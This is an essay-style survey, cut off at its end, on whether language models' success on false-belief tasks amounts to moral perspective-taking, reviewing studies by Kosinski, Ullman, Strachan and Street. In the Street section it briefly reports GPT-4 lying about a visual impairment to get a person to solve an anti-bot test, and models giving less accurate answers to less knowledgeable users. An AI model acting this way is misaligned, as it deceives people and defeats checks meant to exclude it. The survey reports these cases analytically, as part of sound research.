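# Whether language models' theory-of-mind performance amounts to moral perspective-taking

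## What false-belief tests measure and what moral perspective-taking requires

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use these to predict or explain their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first in chimpanzees and then mostly in young children. Their best-known test is the false-belief task, a short story in which a character believes something untrue and the subject has to say what that character thinks or will do. Researchers now give the same stories to language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a language model as a program trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

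Language models now pass many false-belief tests, but researchers disagree about whether they do so by reasoning about minds or by a shortcut that produces right answers without the ability the tests are meant to measure. Even if that were settled, researchers would still dispute whether passing shows moral perspective-taking, which means taking the standpoint of a person affected by an action in a way that bears on what one judges or does. It is far from obvious that working out what somebody believes amounts to that, or even to most of it.

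### Tracking a mind and tracking the world

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the phrase "theory of mind". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man struggling with problems such as reaching bananas that hung overhead or lay outside his cage. She then chose between two photographs, only one of which showed him solving the problem. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed to the man a purpose (he wants the bananas) and some knowledge of how to achieve it.

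Several philosophers replied in the same journal, among them Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain his objection with an example. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in a basket, sees B hunting for food, and expects B to go to the basket. A may have reasoned about what B believes, or may have considered only where the chocolate is, since people tend to go where the things they want are. When B's belief is true, both methods give the same prediction, so an observer can't tell from A's correct predictions which one A used. The predictions differ only when B is wrong about where the chocolate is, because reasoning from B's belief then predicts that B will go somewhere other than the basket.

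The research deals much more with belief than with knowledge because people can believe something false but cannot know it. *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* (Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer, 2022) identifies this possibility of error as the special difficulty that beliefs pose for children.

Even a false-belief test does not quite settle whether a subject attributes beliefs to others. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, also proposed changing the situation while the other party is not looking, but he noticed that a subject could in principle still pass by using rules about behaviour, such as "people go back to where they last saw the thing". He preferred the mental explanation because, if experimenters vary the evidence enough, the behavioural rules become dauntingly complex while the explanation based on beliefs stays simple. This standard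 is sensible for a chimpanzee but weaker for a language model, which has room for a very large number of clumsy rules, and much of the later argument about models is over how to replace it.

Dennett also wanted a different sort of test from the one psychologists built. According to the notes for *An Intellectualist Fossil*, a Neurodiving podcast episode on which he was a guest, he got the idea from a puppet show he watched in 1964, and he thought experimenters should look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter, because answers to verbal questions would be impossible to interpret. Most of the classic experiments nevertheless rely on verbal questions.

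### The moved object

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the first version of the false-belief test in 1983. A character puts an object in one place, somebody moves it while he is away, and the child has to indicate where the character will look when he returns. According to their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three-to-four-year-olds answered correctly in both of two stories, compared with 57% of the four-to-six-year-olds and 86% of the six-to-nine-year-olds.

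Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) used two dolls to act out a simpler version, now the best known, in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne hides the marble in her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is (the box) and where it was at the start (the basket), because a child who missed the move or forgot the start of the story could fail for reasons unrelated to understanding Sally's belief.

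Every child in the study answered those two control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials. But 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both, pointing to where the marble actually was.

The reality and memory questions guard against inattention, but they can't detect a subject who has learned the rule that Sally always looks where the marble was first. That subject would have got a perfect score on the 1985 test. Detecting the rule requires a true-belief control, a matched story in which the character knows the truth. In this version, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is the box.

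| How the subject arrives at an answer | Sally is away during the move | Sally watches the move |
|---|---|---|
| Names the place where the marble is now | Box (wrong) | Box (right) |
| Names the place where the marble started | Basket (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| Works from what Sally saw | Basket (right) | Box (right) |

The possibility in the middle row was never much of a worry with preschoolers, because when they answer wrongly they tend to name the marble's real location. It is the first thing to rule out for a language model, because its training text may well include hundreds of retellings of the Sally and Anne story.

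### The mislabelled container

In the other classic task, a misleading package produces the false belief. Moll and colleagues describe the usual form, in which a packet of Smarties (a brand of chocolate sweets) turns out to hold candles, and the child has to say what somebody who sees only the packet will think is inside. Children younger than four or five typically say candles. In a variant about the child's own belief, the child guesses the contents, sees that the guess was wrong, and then has to report what the guess was. Bloom and German note that younger children typically fail to acknowledge their mistake.

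The version that has become standard for language models uses a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A person who cannot see inside finds the bag and reads the label, so the correct answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. In a true-belief control, she can open the bag and look inside before the question is asked. Keller and Eisenmann describe another control, by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, in which the bag is transparent. She can again see the popcorn, but to answer correctly the test subject must realise that people can see through a transparent bag, which is a fact about bags and not about minds.

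Such small changes to a test item are called perturbations, and they show whether the subject is following the story or a template. Some change the correct answer, as the transparent bag does. Others, such as renaming Sally Priya or replacing the basket with a drawer, should not, so a different answer suggests that the subject is following a template.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and what a correct answer leaves open

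Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief because it is about the world. A belief about someone else's mental state is a higher-order belief. Suppose Sally secretly watches through the window while Anne moves the marble. Sally will look in the box, but Anne doesn't know she was watched and expects Sally to look in the basket. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order question, and children typically manage such questions about two years after first-order ones. Further nesting is possible but becomes difficult, and Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps.

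Bloom and German argue that failing a false-belief test tells an observer little, but that passing can tell more. In the Sally-Anne task, a child has to follow a narrative with two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an outdated photograph, in which nobody has a false belief. And two-year-olds who would fail the Sally-Anne task already adjust to what others know. They name a toy and gesture towards its hiding place more often when asking a parent who did not see where it went. In contrast, Bloom and German say that a chimpanzee passing would be big news. Treating success and failure differently is reasonable for chimpanzees and toddlers, because they have not learned about the tests from the psychology literature. Language models' critics and defenders disagree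 about whether the same reasoning applies to the models.

A correct answer also doesn't show whether the subject would use the belief without being asked about it. In an experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues, which Moll and colleagues recount, eighteen-month-olds saw an adult put an object in a box. Another person then moved it to a second box, either behind the adult's back or in full view, and the adult tried to open the first box. When the adult had missed the move, the infants fetched the object from the second box. When the adult had seen the move, they helped open the empty box, apparently thinking the adult wanted something else from it. Of the later replications, two partly succeeded and one failed, and OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports that most researchers still think theory of mind develops in the preschool years. But if the finding holds, these infants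 used the adult's belief to decide how to help, years before they could have described a belief.

Explicit theory of mind is saying correctly what someone knows, believes or feels when asked directly. Applied theory of mind is taking that mental state into account, unprompted, when predicting or judging what the person does. Infants may have some applied theory of mind without the explicit kind. Language models may show the reverse pattern, reporting what someone believes but then ignoring that belief when judging them.

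### Kinds of perspective

Psychologists use "perspective-taking" for several abilities, not all of which involve beliefs. Visual perspective-taking means working out what someone can see from their position. In Jean Piaget's three-mountains task, a child must say how a model landscape looks from another side of the table. Baron-Cohen and colleagues point out that children can solve such tasks with spatial skill alone, and that autistic children do as well on them as their mental age would predict. Cognitive perspective-taking means working out what another person thinks or knows, which is the ability false-belief tasks are meant to test.

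Affective perspective-taking is working out what another person feels or is about to feel. It can be relevant to false belief because people who are wrong about something are often about to be unpleasantly surprised. Moll, Kane and McGowan (2016) watched the faces of three-year-olds as an agent approached a scene. The children furrowed their brows and bit their lips more when the agent had a false belief than when the agent had a true one, and a second experiment showed the same contrast with an agent who was merely ignorant. The researchers conclude that the children anticipated the agent's surprise and disappointment. That may be right, but a child might equally bite her lip because she is tense herself. It is hard to tell by observing someone whether they know what another person feels (cognitive empathy) or feel something that matches or responds to it (affective empathy).

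None of these abilities requires goodwill toward the other person. Premack and Woodruff filmed their banana problems again with a second actor, "Bill", an acquaintance for whom Sarah had never shown any affection. The first actor, Keith, was her favourite trainer. Sarah now chose between photographs of a good outcome and a bad one, usually a mishap such as falling over the box. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill. Premack and Woodruff caution that she may have thought Bill incompetent, and that choosing a photograph of a fall is very different from pushing someone over. But they think it more likely that she understood what both men were trying to do and wanted only Keith to succeed.

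### Four candidate requirements

So what would a subject need, beyond a correct answer about somebody's beliefs, before it counted as taking that person's standpoint morally? There are four candidates:

1. Representation: the subject represents the affected person's state, meaning what she believes, wants, feels or needs.
2. Application: the subject uses that state, without a prompt, when it judges or decides.
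3. Weight: the affected person's interests count as a reason in the judgement or decision.
4. Feeling: the subject feels something in response, either an emotion that matches hers or concern, which is being moved to protect or promote her good for her own sake.

The list is meant for comparing the views. It is not an established taxonomy, and not everyone who holds these views puts them in these terms. The views differ over which items are necessary. Those who credit models with reasoning about beliefs and those who suspect a shortcut disagree mostly about representation and, to a lesser extent, about application. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that taking up another's standpoint requires feeling. Others think that due weight is enough, whatever the agent feels.

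### Three car sellers

A hypothetical case shows how someone can meet some of the requirements without meeting others. Three people are each selling a used car with a leaking brake line. Each buyer has noticed a recent service sticker on the windscreen and concluded that the brakes are sound. Each seller knows about the leak and knows what the buyer thinks. The first tells the buyer about the leak. The second taps the sticker approvingly and holds out for the full price. The third continues with the paperwork, exactly as he would have done if the buyer had known.

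All three sellers pass the false-belief test. When asked whether the buyer thinks the brakes work, they say yes, and when asked whether she will have them checked before she drives home, they say no. In the true-belief control, where the buyer has read a mechanic's report, all three correctly change their answers. A harder test of the same kind would not distinguish them either, because they all know the same things about the buyer's mind.

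The third seller has the buyer's belief available and makes no use of it, so he satisfies representation and stops there. The second applies it thoroughly. He may even need more theory of mind than the honest seller does, since he has to keep track of whether the buyer suspects that he knows about the leak. Keller and Eisenmann repeat a remark of Wimmer and Perner's that deceiving someone takes theory of mind, because the deceiver has to treat the victim's wrong belief as a sub-goal of the plan. The children in the 1983 study could already see one belief serving opposite ends. Of those who understood where the character thought the object was, 85% also predicted that he would send a friend to that place and a rival to the other one. (The rival, thanks to the character's mistake, would have found it.)

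The first seller is probably the good case, but he might have given the warning only because his employer was fined last year for hiding a defect, in which case the buyer's safety didn't matter to him. Or he might read the same brake warning to every customer, including the mechanic who wrote the report, in which case the warning doesn't depend on what this buyer believes. To tell these sellers apart, we have to change the threat of a fine and the buyer's knowledge one at a time and see whether the warning changes. Even a seller who passes these tests might feel nothing for the buyer, and the second seller might feel bad for the buyer and take the money anyway.

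The buyer's daughter, who will be riding in the back seat, also has something at stake. An affected person is anyone whose interests an action touches, whether or not they take part in the conversation. The daughter qualifies even if she has never thought about the brakes and so has no false belief about them that a test could measure.

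## The view that models can reason about what others believe

Some researchers hold that language models pass false-belief tests at least partly by keeping track of what the characters believe. They argue that this is the ability the tests were meant to detect, and that good experiments can rule out the obvious ways of passing without it. They rarely claim that the models have minds like ours. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and concerns models that newer ones have long since surpassed, but the argument based on it is still current.

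Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, thinks that theory of mind could appear in a model without anybody designing it. People's words depend on what they believe, want and feel, so a program that has to predict those words would benefit from modelling those mental states. He told PsyPost that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind" (*Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, 2025). This argument gives a reason to look for the ability, but it doesn't show that training produces it, because a model could instead learn a cruder rule that predicts the next word nearly as well.

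### Forty stories and their controls

Kosinski published his first results in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model solved 70% of his false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. After criticism from reviewers, he rewrote the tasks and added true-belief controls. The revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), went through several drafts before the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it in 2024.

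The test has forty false-belief tasks, half with mislabelled containers and half with moved objects. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories in August 2021, a month before the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each task comes in eight versions. In the false-belief version of one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. In one control she opens the bag first, in another the label is correct, and in the third a cousin phones to tell her what the bag holds and she believes it. The other four versions swap the popcorn and the chocolate.

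After each version, the model had to complete two sentences, one about what is in the bag and one about what Sam tells a friend she has found. It got credit for a task only if all sixteen completions were right. Random guessing between the two snacks would achieve that about once in 65,000 attempts, and a rule such as "Sam is always wrong" fails on the first control.

| Model | Date | Tasks solved | Kosinski's comparison with children |
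|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models | 2018–2020 | 0% | None |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | January 2022 | 5% | Below three-year-olds |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | November 2022 | 20% | Below three-year-olds |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 20% | Below three-year-olds |
| ChatGPT-4 | June 2023 | 75% | Level with six-year-olds |

The children's ages come from a meta-analysis of 178 studies and are only a rough guide. Children don't usually have to give sixteen right answers to earn one point, so ChatGPT-4 met a stricter standard than the six-year-olds did. The comparison also depends heavily on the method. The January 2022 model is the one that had matched six-year-olds in the first report. Its successor, davinci-003, fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories and to 20% when he added the controls, whereas ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. The controls should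 have this effect if ChatGPT-4 was following the stories and davinci-003 mostly wasn't.

Kosinski also fed ChatGPT-4 the stories one sentence at a time. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled as chocolate. The model first predicted that Sam would know the bag held popcorn. Its prediction shifted to chocolate as the story mentioned the false label and then that she hadn't looked inside. When Kosinski asked it only to complete the sentence about what was in the bag, it also described Sam's surprise at the mismatch. This is a small sign of applied theory of mind, because he hadn't asked about her state of mind.

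Some of Kosinski's other evidence is weaker. Models' scores on the container and moved-object tasks correlate almost perfectly (0.98), which he takes as a sign of a single underlying ability. But most of the eleven models scored zero or close to it on both kinds of task, which makes a high correlation easy to get. ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the container tasks but only 60% of the moved-object tasks. Kosinski concedes that memory and surface patterns probably explain some of the right answers, but he thinks they are unlikely to explain all of them.

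### What Lisa knew about the curtains

A model might handle Kosinski's stories but understand little else about people, so *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used five kinds of test: false belief, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" involving things like misdirection. The researchers gave each test fifteen times, in fresh sessions, to GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. About fifty people took each test, and the human sample came to 1,907 with the follow-up experiments. The researchers also wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones, in case the models had memorised the originals.

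Both people and models answered almost all the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 outscored the human sample on the tests of irony, hints and strange stories, but it did clearly worse than people on faux pas, the test closest to ordinary moral life because someone in each story gets hurt.

In one of the stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits and calls them horrible. To understand what went wrong, a reader must see that Jill will be hurt and that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to reply that this was unclear from the story. That answer is strictly true but is scored as a mistake.

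Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have inferred nothing about Lisa's knowledge, produced several possibilities without ranking them, or identified the most likely one but declined to commit to it. So they asked instead whether Lisa *more likely* knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

"Didn't know" was the right answer for every story in the original faux pas test, so a model that always assumed the speaker was ignorant would have got a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote new stories in three variants, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted with the variants, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original test, but its answers did not distinguish remarks that suggested knowledge from those that suggested neither. Its near-perfect score on the original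 test probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could make the inference but did not commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to assert things without evidence. The follow-up tests support this conclusion well. However, a model that can infer what Lisa probably knew may still not use that inference when it answers a plain question about her, which matters for moral perspective-taking.

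### Beliefs inside beliefs

Adults can follow several layers of belief about belief. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested how many layers models can follow, querying them in 2023 and January 2024. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, and asked whether statements about the characters' mental states were true or false. Other statements covered only facts in the story, to check whether a model had kept track of it. More than 29,000 people in the UK judged one statement each.

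The researchers count the reasoner's own thought as the first layer, so they classify "I think that you believe" as second-order. They also classify the question about where Sally will look as second-order, though most psychologists call it first-order.

| Order, on this count | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
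| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

The other three models did much worse. One of them, LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and so scored 50%.

Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, but the difference was not significant in their own test. People's lead at the fifth order was significant. Each order has only fourteen statements, so a few unusual ones could change a score substantially. The human scores are based on whether the majority got each statement right. A majority is usually more reliable than one reader, so GPT-4 may compare better with a typical individual than the table suggests.

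The researchers see evidence of "some ToM capabilities" that go beyond superficial statistics, but they explicitly do not conclude that the models have theory of mind. They point out that good performance and real competence do not always go together in people either. Some autistic people, for example, pass structured tests but find it hard to apply the same reasoning spontaneously.

### Newer models, and games against an opponent

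By the end of 2025, the older tests had become too easy to tell the best models apart. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions of 46 kinds. Models from 2023 such as Llama-2 scored about 50%, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. On questions from established tests, scores clustered between 90% and 100%.

The exception was working out what someone else can perceive from where they are, on which the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, which may have hurt them on spatial puzzles. The failure is evidence against the claim that models have the full range of human perspective-taking, but it is weaker evidence about whether they track beliefs, because people can solve many such puzzles by spatial skill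 alone.

In all these tests, the model reads about characters and judges them from outside. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play two games themselves, and compared 2,099 model runs with 251 human players. "Mentalization" is another word for theory of mind that emphasizes using it to guide one's own choices.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The people and the models always played the employee. The employer was a program that tracked their choices and accounted for how its own choices would shape their expectations. A simple strategy for the employee is to repeat whatever has worked. A better one is to predict the employer's moves from its past ones, and an even better one is to consider how the employer will react to being predicted.

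Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 shirked in about 95% of rounds and earned an average of 0.37 per round, while people averaged 0.55. When told to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 0.56. GPT-5, a reasoning model, earned 0.53 without that instruction, which is statistically indistinguishable from the human result. A strategy that considers the employer's reaction best fitted the choices of both GPT-5 and the human players.

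The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs, each reasoning one step further than the last. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better and outscored people against all three.

The conditions somewhat favored the models, which had a record of the last ten rounds in each prompt and no time limit, while people had three seconds and their own memories. The researchers also had to infer strategies from choices. In the inspection game, simulating the strategy they inferred for GPT-5 reproduced the model's earnings but not how often it changed its move. A model might also do well at these games by finding patterns in the written record, without reasoning about what its opponent believes.

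Still, this is better evidence of application than a correct answer about Sally, because the model has to act on its estimate of what the other side expects. It uses that estimate to win, much as the car seller who taps the service sticker uses the buyer's belief.

### The argument from consistency

In a standard test of whether children understand belief, Sally leaves an object in a basket and someone moves it to a box. Psychologists credit a six-year-old with understanding belief if she says Sally will look in the basket when Sally missed the move, and in the box when Sally watched it. They don't examine the child's brain first. On this view, a model that gives the same answers under stricter scoring shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a dilemma that it traces to Kosinski. Either the tests are valid and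 the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests, perhaps even those they use on children.

An old objection is that a computer only follows instructions. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. People outside may think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Kosinski agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but says he should be compared to a single neuron, which also just processes its input and passes on the result.

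Kosinski asks the reader to imagine a Chinese speaker's brain in which every neuron is replaced by a tiny Chinese room, whose operator follows instructions without understanding Chinese, and which copies the neuron's behaviour perfectly. He thinks the whole brain would still understand Chinese, though none of the operators do. He then imagines starting with one room, adding millions more, training the network to predict Chinese text, and extending it until it becomes the replica brain. He argues that theory of mind must appear at some point in this process, but he doesn't say when, and he leaves the reader to decide whether present models have reached that point.

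The thought experiment is useful against the claim that no network of simple parts could ever have theory of mind. Somebody who rejects that claim can still doubt that a particular network has it. (And somebody who doesn't believe that the replica brain would understand anything can stop at the first step.)

The consistency argument is stronger, but its dilemma can be avoided because a test can be valid for one kind of subject and invalid for another. A spelling test doesn't measure the spelling of a pupil who has seen the answers, but it still works for the other pupils. A language model may well have been trained on the research on false belief, which a six-year-old has not read. The argument therefore depends on whether controls like Kosinski's exclude the shortcuts available to a model, which may be quite different from those available to a child.

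Researchers also disagree about what would settle this. Some ask only that a model match human behaviour, while others want it to match the underlying computation as well. Street and colleagues lean towards the first camp, arguing that a model's process need not resemble ours if it is general and robust. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, prefer a separate term, "artificial theory of mind", for something that resembles the human ability in performance but differs from it internally. The evidence on both points is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success remains brittle under simple perturbations, and Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, trace much of that success to mechanisms that aren't specific to reasoning about minds.

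### The exchange in PNAS

*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a letter about Kosinski's study, published in PNAS in July 2025. Pang and colleagues start from animal research and Morgan's Canon, the maxim that researchers should prefer explanations that use simpler mental faculties. They concede that the maxim may lack justification, but warn that ignoring simple associative learning is also a mistake. Kosinski excluded some simple rules, but they want researchers to exclude associative learning too, and to build a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers have done with animal behaviour.

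Some researchers suspect that developers may have trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, because performance jumped so suddenly. But much of that jump could come from the scoring rule, which counts a task as solved only if the model gets all sixteen completions right. A model that gets each completion right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would solve about 19% of tasks. At 98%, it would solve about 72%. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how a modest improvement on each completion can look like a leap from 20% to 75%.

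Pang and colleagues also propose a test with a transparent container. They say that if a model still predicts a false belief, that would indicate explicit training. Kosinski had already suggested that models may fail such tests because they don't grasp what transparency implies. He compares this to poor children who failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know the word "regatta". Both explanations are possible, and asking the model further questions about what the character can see would help to distinguish them.

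A more general worry in the letter is that people with theory of mind wrote the training text and gave the feedback that shaped the models, so patterns in that material might be enough to pass the tests. Tasks with an entirely new structure would address this, but Kosinski's were new mainly in their details. Kosinski doesn't treat exposure to such text as a flaw, because he hypothesizes that models acquire the ability from stories about people with false beliefs. He notes that children also seem to learn partly from stories. He does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. The letter allows that models may have genuine theory of mind and says only that it is premature to credit them with it.

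### How far proponents go towards morality

Winnie Street, who also led the higher-order study, has worked out the moral side in most detail. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024), she considers what theory of mind in language models would mean for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. She links theory of mind to cognitive rather than affective empathy. A model that recognises distress could respond more sympathetically, which she thinks might help in psychological support or the care of elderly people, though users might also come to depend on it.

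Street argues that because people consider what a wrongdoer believed and wanted when assigning blame, a model that can infer beliefs and wants should be better placed to reach moral judgements like ours. If a user asks about a friend who left them off a guest list, the model might say that an accidental omission is no reason for a grudge. If it infers that a user means harm, it might refuse to explain which compounds make a dangerous chemical. Street also notes that people's moral judgements affect the intentions they infer, as they more readily assume that an act was intentional when they disapprove of the outcome. She would prefer that models with serious responsibilities did not copy this tendency.

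Most of this concerns the person being judged, but Street also considers affected people when she discusses how a model might choose between possible responses. The model could predict how each response would change the thoughts and feelings of everyone affected, then weigh those effects "according to the demands of a given principle". Her example of a principle comes from the written constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Theory of mind would therefore help with two of the four candidate requirements for moral perspective-taking, representation and application, but the weight given to each effect would have to come from the developer's principle.

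Of those who hold this view, Street comes closest to saying that the ability brings concern for others with it. She writes that because children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, we might expect it to push models towards prosocial behaviour. But she also cites contrary evidence. Ringleader bullies have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. She also cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less knowledgeable, and a case in which GPT-4 told a person that it had a visual impairment so that the person would solve an online test meant to keep out machines. Her suggestion is about how models would behave, and she doesn't say that they would care about anyone for that person's own sake.

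Kosinski calls theory of mind central to human empathy and moral judgement, but he expects machines that track people's mental states to get better at deceit and psychological abuse as well as at giving advice and calming conflicts. Sohail and colleagues report the common criticism that AI systems lack both affective empathy and "motivational" empathy (roughly, being moved to help), and they don't dispute it.

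## The view that the success is a shortcut that small changes expose

Other researchers think language models pass false-belief tests largely by recognising a familiar kind of story. A model trained on many retellings of the Sally and Anne story could learn that people look where they last left things, or that whoever reads a label believes it. It could apply either rule without working out what anyone in the story has seen. These researchers accept that the scores are high, but they make small changes to the stories to test whether such a rule produces the answers.

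### Eight changes to two stories

The best-known attempt is *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which appeared in February 2023, the same month as Kosinski's first report. Ullman took two stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had passed in that report and wrote four variants of each. Like Kosinski, he gave the model an unfinished sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word.

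In the container story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn that she can't see into and reads its label, which says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 99%. In the altered story, the bag is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn when she reads the label. She should now believe that the bag is full of popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate", at 95%.

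In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes home. The model also completed a second sentence for each story. In Sam's story, she is delighted with her find, and the sentence is about what she loves eating. In the cat story, the sentence is about where the character will look for the cat.

| Change to the story | What the character should think | Wrong answer, first sentence | Wrong answer, second sentence |
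|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing definite | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are glass and clear plastic | Box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket, then *on* the box | Box | 97% | 74% |
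| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 got one of these sixteen completions right. With the transparent bag, it rated popcorn as the more likely thing for Sam to love eating, at 58%. Ullman at first reported an error there too, but later found that an extra space before one sentence in his prompt had been enough to make the model favor chocolate.

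Some of the variants are better evidence than others. If Sam can't read, neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate" is a correct ending, though it is still strange that the model gave chocolate 98%. The phone-call story keeps a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was out, which could reasonably confuse a reader. In the glass-chest story, John may not have looked at the chest yet. But Ullman reports that the errors persisted when he added that John looks carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

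The two failures hardest to explain away involve characters who placed the object themselves. Sam put the popcorn in the bag, and Mark put the cat in the box. Neither story depends on lines of sight or the properties of plastic, so a reader only has to remember who did what. GPT-3.5 treated both characters as though they had been tricked.

### Why a failure might count for more than a success

Ullman uses an arithmetic example to argue against dismissing the eight failures as outliers among many correct answers. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would not show that it is more than 99% of the way to multiplication. The failure suggests that it memorised the small products, because a general method for multiplying would also work on larger numbers.

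A calculation with invented numbers shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose that a model either tracks beliefs or uses a shortcut, and that an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the model tracks beliefs ÷ chance of the result if it uses a shortcut)

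The table applies the rule to five possible results. All the percentages in it are illustrative.

| Result | Chance if it tracks beliefs | Chance if it uses a shortcut | Ratio | Confidence that it tracks beliefs, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an ordinary item | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Passes a perturbed item | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Fails a perturbed item | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |
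| Fails a perturbed item that is hard for some other reason | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Passes a perturbed item like ones in its training text | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 52% |

Passing an ordinary item is almost no evidence against the shortcut, because a model using the shortcut would pass nearly as often. A hundred passes don't add up to strong evidence either, since a shortcut that works on the first item will probably work on the other ninety-nine. If the passes were independent, together they would multiply the odds against the shortcut by more than two hundred.

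The calculation supports Ullman on the arithmetic example, but it also limits his slogan, since failures don't count for more simply because they are failures. The perturbed items are informative whether a model passes or fails them, so passing them should greatly increase our confidence in the model.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the observer thought theory of mind was at the start. Ullman thinks observers should begin with a strong presumption against it in machines, because people readily see minds where there are none. An observer who starts by giving theory of mind a 10% chance instead of 50%, and then sees the model pass one perturbed item, ends up at 47%, which still leaves the shortcut slightly more likely.

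The last row of the table is why Ullman declined to publish a program for generating variants. Developers could train a model to pass the variants without anyone learning how it does so. He apologises in a footnote because his own paper has probably caused the same problem. He also expected later models to pass his variants, but argued that this would not necessarily show they had theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who wishes you a nice day, but not a recorded message triggered by a motion detector. He therefore thinks one can trust the tests for children and still doubt that a machine that passes them has theory of mind. He does not think machines are incapable of it, and he would like researchers to combine language models with programs built to reason about other agents.

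### Failing for some other reason

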